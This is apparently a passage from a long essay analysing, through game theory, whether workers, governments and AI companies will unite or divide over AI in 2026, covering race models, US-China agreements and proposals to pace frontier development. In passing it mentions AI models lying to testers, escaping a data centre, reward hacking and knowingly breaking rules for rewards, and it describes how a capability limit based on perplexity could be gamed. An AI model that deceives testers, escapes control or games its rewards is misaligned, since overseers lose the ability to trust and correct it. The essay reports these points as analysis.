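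Without the rule, two parts could merge and leave the third outside. The movement would then have two parts, which the formula treats as equally strong, and a 38.7 per cent chance of winning. That chance is worth 38.7 to the third part, which bears no cost if it stays out. Joining would give it 60 minus the cost of 25, or 35. It therefore stays out, and the movement's chance of winning is 38.7 per cent instead of 60.

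The rule also lets a member who distrusts the others vote for unity safely, because she has to contribute only if they all vote for it too. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a polity that resists alone can lose everything. Park and Tegmark check only whether any member would vote no when all the others vote yes. Unity can still fail if each member expects someone else to veto it, because her own vote then changes nothing and she may as well refuse.

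*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a different setting, without a veto, in which firms decide how many workers to replace. A firm that automates keeps the savings, but every firm loses sales when the dismissed workers stop spending. Firms could agree to automate less, but in the simplest version of the model, each firm gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. The agreement therefore fails even if negotiating it costs nothing.

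Nobody in Park and Tegmark's model divides anyone, despite the paper's title. The replacement movement has a fixed strength and a fixed number of parts. It can't pay one group of workers to break with the rest, as the sellers in Landeo and Spier's experiments could with their buyers. The parts of the pro-human movement have no old quarrels with one another, so the model leaves out the main reason Tlaxcala and the Mexica fought on different sides.

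In the gambling game, a movement that has lost four of its five parts fights its next battle at the same odds as its first, though in reality defeats usually weaken the loser. The result also depends heavily on how divided the other side is. If the replacement movement in the example had one part instead of ten, a united pro-human movement would win only 20 per cent of the time. Park and Tegmark suggest helping whistleblowers inside AI companies as a way to divide the opponent. But by their formula, splitting a united opponent into two would lower the pro-human movement's chance to 14 per cent, because the opponent could then survive a defeat.

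### Quotations, litter and divided armies

To support the model, Park and Tegmark collected remarks by AI industry leaders that might encourage each of the five attitudes. For complacency, they quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. For defeatism, they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

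They acknowledge that such remarks don't prove anyone intended to divide people. The remarks don't show an effect either, since nobody measured how listeners reacted. Altman's remarks could just as easily have alarmed people into action.

Park and Tegmark's corporate examples come closer to showing intent. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created the anti-litter group Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements encouraged people to blame themselves for waste. Park and Tegmark argue that this split environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. The companies clearly had a motive, but Park and Tegmark give little evidence that the split happened.

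Most of the military examples involve divided armies, not separate peoples who failed to combine. In the Libyan campaign of 1940–41, a British force of 36,000 defeated 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support each other. Unlike illustrators and lawyers, the Italians had a commander who could have ordered them closer together. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottoman Empire split its own armies and lost to an alliance of four states. Only Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97 is a good example of separate peoples failing to combine. With 38,000 men he faced 52,000 from Austria and Piedmont, forced Piedmont to surrender and then beat Austria.

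Park and Tegmark's most encouraging case is the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike. After 146 days, the writers won significant protections against AI, which helped the actors win theirs. Park and Tegmark credit the writers' decision to act early. But the writers won these terms from the studios, which Park and Tegmark think AI companies also threaten and which might have been the writers' allies. The strike shows that one well-organised group can win concessions from its employers, but it is weaker evidence of whether current and future victims would unite.

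### Are present and future victims really divided?

Nobody seems to have extended the model, but later studies are relevant to its assumptions. Park and Tegmark start from infighting between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future ones. Among researchers, these groups roughly correspond to the fields of AI ethics, which studies problems such as bias, and AI safety, which studies problems such as loss of control.

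Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. The fields are clearly separate, but this doesn't show that they are hostile to each other, because specialists everywhere write mostly with others in their own field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance.

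Public fear of a future AI catastrophe doesn't seem to displace concern about the present. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI catastrophes rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently become less concerned about harms such as bias and job losses. In one experiment they seemed to rate the impact of present harms slightly lower, but this effect did not appear in a larger experiment.

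*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments can't settle whether institutions neglect present harms when they decide what to fund or regulate. Park and Tegmark also worried about the opposite distraction, and criticised Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for stressing familiar misuses of AI over a possible later crisis.

Opinion polls offer some support for naivety. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that between 63 and 74 per cent of Americans in every age group expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. According to TechSpot, 70 per cent of respondents to a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of employed people feared that AI would make their own jobs obsolete. That share was up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Gallup found a similar rise, to 27 per cent, in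 the share of workers who worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

Workers may be underestimating their own danger, as the model suggests, but expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs doesn't contradict expecting to keep your own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, most workers would be right to expect both.

Warnings about jobs may also mobilise people better than warnings about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy. Saying that a message is moving is also much easier than making a sacrifice to protect a stranger's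 job.

Collaborationism may not always be a mistake, either. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs if someone guaranteed them their current salary, though a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120 per cent of it. A worker who expects such an income could reasonably welcome replacement, so a believable promise of that income might divide the pro-human movement more effectively than the remarks that Park and Tegmark collected. She would still have to consider who could ensure that the payments continued once nobody needed her labour.

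## Are governments and AI companies uniting or splitting?

As far as anyone knows, no AI has yet bargained with governments the way an encroaching power would, so the divisions of 2026 come from people competing to build AI. The closest precedent is probably New Zealand in the 1820s, where each tribe bought muskets because its neighbours might buy them. States and companies build AI for similar reasons. To unite against the danger, they would mostly have to agree to restrain themselves.

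### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, spent three days in Washington with Donald Trump. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI before he arrived, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI) and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

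Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI that escaped from a Chinese data centre and spread abroad would presumably justify using it. A laboratory that caught its newest model lying to testers might decide that this did not, although such a warning would come earlier and be more useful.

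The United States also set limits on cooperation. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

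Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more encouraging in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always align.

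Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. Neither country would let AI start a major military operation on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

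The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article doesn't mention a military agreement. Such summaries leave a good deal out, so the omission doesn't mean China disputes the agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Keeping a human "involved" could mean that a person chooses every target, or only that a person presses a button when a computer prompts them.

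The promise was also easy to make, because few leaders want a machine to start a war without their approval. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant, said of farm trade that the two sides might build trust by starting with something relatively easy. They may have done the same with military AI.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So within a week the American government agreed on a safety principle with China and tried to slow China down. Bessent saw no conflict because he considered the military agreement unrelated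 to competition.

### Is China racing?

Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the fullest case for staying ahead in a 2024 argument that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He did not trust a treaty between two closely matched countries. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes his reason, that either side could too easily break out of the treaty and reach a decisive advantage.

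Several American institutions and companies have used similar language. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human mental work. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has called for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

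In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues questioned whether China was in this race. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they thought China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some people who tell this story probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat, as industries and armed services have done before.

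China's public behaviour can't settle the matter, because a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it. The chip trade is ambiguous too. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, which might suggest a lack of urgency. But he thought this was because China was trying to build its own, which might suggest urgency. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington wouldn't have allowed those sales if it had been racing consistently itself.

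They worry most that believing in a race could start one. If China hears often enough that the winner will dominate the world, it may feel compelled to compete. The United States might then lose the race, or provoke a war over Taiwan or an approaching breakthrough. Or both countries might lose control of the AI they had built.

Aschenbrenner also feared losing control, which was partly why he wanted a lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. He also assumed that the leading government would use its lead to work on safety. The second assumption looks weaker after September, when Trump gave American leadership as his reason for not adding guardrails.

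### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, the same game the musket buyers were stuck in. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) tested this with a model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They found that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag-hunt coordination game.

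In their model, two equally strong countries each choose careful or fast development, and one of them builds AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careful, its chance falls to *x*. If either country chooses fast development, both bear an expected loss *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

A country that goes fast while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected winnings. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and a coordination game if it is less.

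Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating a fast one. Going fast against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which adds 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24, to its expected payoff. The table shows one country's expected payoff with a low and a high penalty for going fast.

| Cost to both if either goes fast | The country's choice | Rival careful | Rival fast |
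| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Fast | 74 | 50 |
| 40 | Careful | 60 | −4 |
| 40 | Fast | 44 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by going fast whatever its rival does. So both go fast and get 50, although they could have had 60 by both being careful. When the cost is 40, a country whose rival is careful would be 16 worse off if it went fast, so an agreement to be careful can hold. But each must be more than 60 per cent sure that the other will be careful, because a careful country does badly against a fast one.

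In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They think its dangers are so extreme that each country would rather cooperate, as long as the other does too. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when a model of the race includes risks such as misuse and misalignment. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) suggest that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium.

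*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author teaches philosophy, gives a rule for how large the danger must be before the race becomes a stag hunt. If losing control of AI would be as bad as winning would be good, the chance of losing control has to pass 50 per cent. If it would be nine times as bad, the chance has to pass only 10 per cent. The heads of two AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

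In that model, it makes no difference how terrible it would be to lose to the rival. This is surprising, since people who favour racing talk mostly about that. But the fear of losing gives a country a reason to race only if its rival is racing, so it is no reason to break an agreement that the rival is keeping. A reader of the essay raised the better objection that a leader might value winning enormously, for example because superintelligence could cure ageing in his lifetime. The danger would then have to be greater before he preferred an agreement.

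In all these models, the two countries agree about the danger. Suppose the United States puts the cost at 10 and China puts it at 40. The United States goes fast whatever China does, and China foresees this and goes fast too, so the less worried country determines the outcome for both. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many developers determines the outcome for everyone.

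The RAND model may also make matching a fast rival look too attractive, because it assumes that two fast countries cause no more harm than one. With these numbers, if the second fast country added more than 24 to the harm, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival went fast. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what leaders believe about the danger.

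### Why the remedy depends on the game

If the race is a stag hunt, each government mainly needs good evidence that the other is being careful. An incident channel, shared testing methods and visits by inspectors could be enough, because neither would want to race ahead if it knew the other was holding back. Talking would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by going fast.

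It would then have to change the payoffs, perhaps by sharing the benefits of AI. In the low-cost case above, if the winner promised enough help to make second place worth 70 instead of 20, going fast would gain only 9. That is less than the cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. But as with Cortés's promise to Tlaxcala's kings, the help would be due only when the winner no longer needed anyone's cooperation, in this case after it had built AGI.

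Punishment is another way to change the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. The first time anyone is caught cheating, the restraint ends for good, as in the tribes' imagined agreement about muskets.

Suppose again that the loss is the smaller one, 10, and that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year. A country that cheats for one year before its rival notices has a 20 per cent chance of turning its head start into a gain of 24, so the head start is worth 4.8 on average. That is less than the loss of 10 that cheating brings on, so the country is better off not cheating. If it can hide for three years, the chance that AGI arrives in that time is 49 per cent. The head start is then worth 11.7 on average, and the country is better off cheating.

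| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Value of cheating unseen for one year | For three years | Cost of cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 11.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 12 | 21 | 10 |

These figures exclude what the countries earn from AI while they wait, which Abraham and colleagues include. As AGI gets closer, inspectors have to catch cheating sooner. At 50 per cent a year, catching it within a year is too late. An agreement that would have held when AGI seemed decades away may therefore fail just when people start to take AGI seriously.

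Inspectors would find AI hard to check. Rendall and colleagues note that it can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. In the long run, better algorithms might let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so counting chips would no longer be enough.

They have more hope for joint work on safety. No government wants its rival to lose control of an AI, so a government may gain by giving away a safety method even if it gets nothing back. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing safety methods works in either game, though each government may still hope that somebody else will pay for the research.

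### Company heads ask for a slowdown

AI companies have the same problem as governments, except that American companies share a government that could bind them all. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

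Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, three of his main competitors, backed him. Rivals this fierce rarely ask publicly for the same restraint. Their companies kept building, as they would if each was waiting for the others, but also if none of them meant it.

At the end of September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of them, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

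A common deadline helps limit free-riding, because a company that pays for an auditor can see whether its competitors have done the same. The Treaty of Chaumont of 1814 similarly let each ally send officers to watch the others' armies. Those officers worked for the other allies, but an auditor who depends on a company for business has some reason to please it. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces no fine, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps Trump's displeasure.

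In November Amodei asked for stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company with a much more powerful new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

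A law would deal with both distrust and free-riding among American companies, since each would know that the others had to obey it. But it would not bind Chinese companies, and the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason to avoid regulation.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026) by the news site Axios. He meant that an industry was trying to shape rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford evaluators and paperwork that might ruin a small competitor. Amodei could sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rules that cost Anthropic least.

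The waiting period doesn't fit Sacks's accusation very well, though. It would hurt the company with the strongest model most, because rivals could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. A leader that wanted rules only to protect its position would probably leave out the waiting period. A company that expected to fall behind might like it, so support for it is more convincing when it comes from the leader.

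### A limit needs a yardstick

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, who also leads OpenAI, went further by proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

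To know when a model had reached a limit, the laboratories would need a measure they all trusted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better, and a score of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power, and a model can't easily do well on unfamiliar text by luck.

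Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Companies that cheat on tests usually do so to make a model look better, but under a limit they would want it to look worse. A company might, for instance, leave the kind of text that the inspectors use out of the training data. The model would then predict that text badly and stay under the limit, but still be just as good at chemistry or hacking.

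Kaplan also warned that the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make the model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. After the naval treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' battleships, their navies similarly put more money into cruisers. The shift to reinforcement learning could make AI more dangerous, because models trained this way often find unintended routes to their rewards. Rendall and colleagues cite recent cases in which AIs knowingly broke rules to get rewards.

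Judging by Kaplan's own figures, measuring computing power would not be a simple substitute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders' public estimates had typically been too high. If outside experts misjudge a company that publishes a good deal about its work, they would probably do worse with one that wanted to mislead them. Inspectors would need access to the training itself, which companies guard from each other and governments treat as a matter of national security.

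The dispute could reflect distrust, or two laboratories taking a hard technical problem seriously. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, which supports the second explanation, since he had little reason to do either if he only wanted the proposal to fail.

### Rivalry, favour, free-riding or distrust?

It helped to distinguish the motives of kings by asking what a threatened polity would have done if it had been sure of its neighbours. A similar question for governments and companies is what each would do if it were sure that its competitors would hold back. The table sorts the events of 2026 by this question and lists each sign of unity beside the problem it might reduce.

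| Explanation | Signs of division | Signs of unity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older rivalry | New American limits on chips for China; Trump's reluctance to add guardrails; Kratsios's rejection of global governance | The Shenzhen agreement on military AI; Xi's call for coordination on safety |
| Bidding for favour | Zuckerberg's call for help against foreign rivals; the motive that Sacks sees in Amodei's plan | Three competitors' support for Amodei's September call |
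| Free-riding | Voluntary commitments that a company can quietly neglect | The staff letter; the accord's common deadline; the law that Amodei wants |
| Distrust | The undefined "incident"; doubts about perplexity as a yardstick | The incident channel; the dialogue on testing methods; OpenAI's proposed limits; Kaplan's figures and offer to collaborate |

There are at least as many signs of unity as of division, but the signs of unity have mostly involved less sacrifice. The chip limits, a sign of division, are already costing American companies sales. The channel, the dialogue and the military promise have so far required little sacrifice from either government, and OpenAI's limits are still only a proposal. The accord's auditors may be the first exception, if the companies hire people who are willing to embarrass them.

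Bidding for favour fits least well, because no encroacher is handing out rewards. Companies want money and government support, and governments want military and economic power. AI can bring them these things without making any offers, much as muskets did.

Free-riding and distrust are hard to tell apart among the companies. A company head who is willing to slow down if the others do sounds the same as one who hopes that only the others will. Their promises may not reveal which kind they are, since participants in the games with uncertain thresholds promised more than they gave.

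Trump's case looks clearer. He said he held back from new guardrails to keep the American lead, and that lead would grow if China slowed down. This points to rivalry, and better evidence about China's intentions might not change his mind.

He may also doubt that AI could ever become an encroacher, much as the bystander in Che and colleagues' model doubts that she is next. He would then see the chip limits as ordinary competition with China, with no common enemy to unite against. Learning more about AI might change his mind in a way that learning more about Beijing wouldn't. If the two governments used their new channel to report what their own AI systems had done wrong, each would learn something about both AI and the other government.
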